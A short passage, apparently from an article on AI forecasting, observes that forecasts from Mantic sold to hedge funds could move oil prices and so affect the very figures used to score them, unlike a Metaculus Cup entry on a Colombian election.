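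They are also the forecasts most likely to affect what happens. An entry in the Metaculus Cup has little effect on a Colombian election, but hedge funds are already keen to buy Mantic's forecasts. If enough of them traded on a forecast of the oil price, their trades would change the price used to score it.
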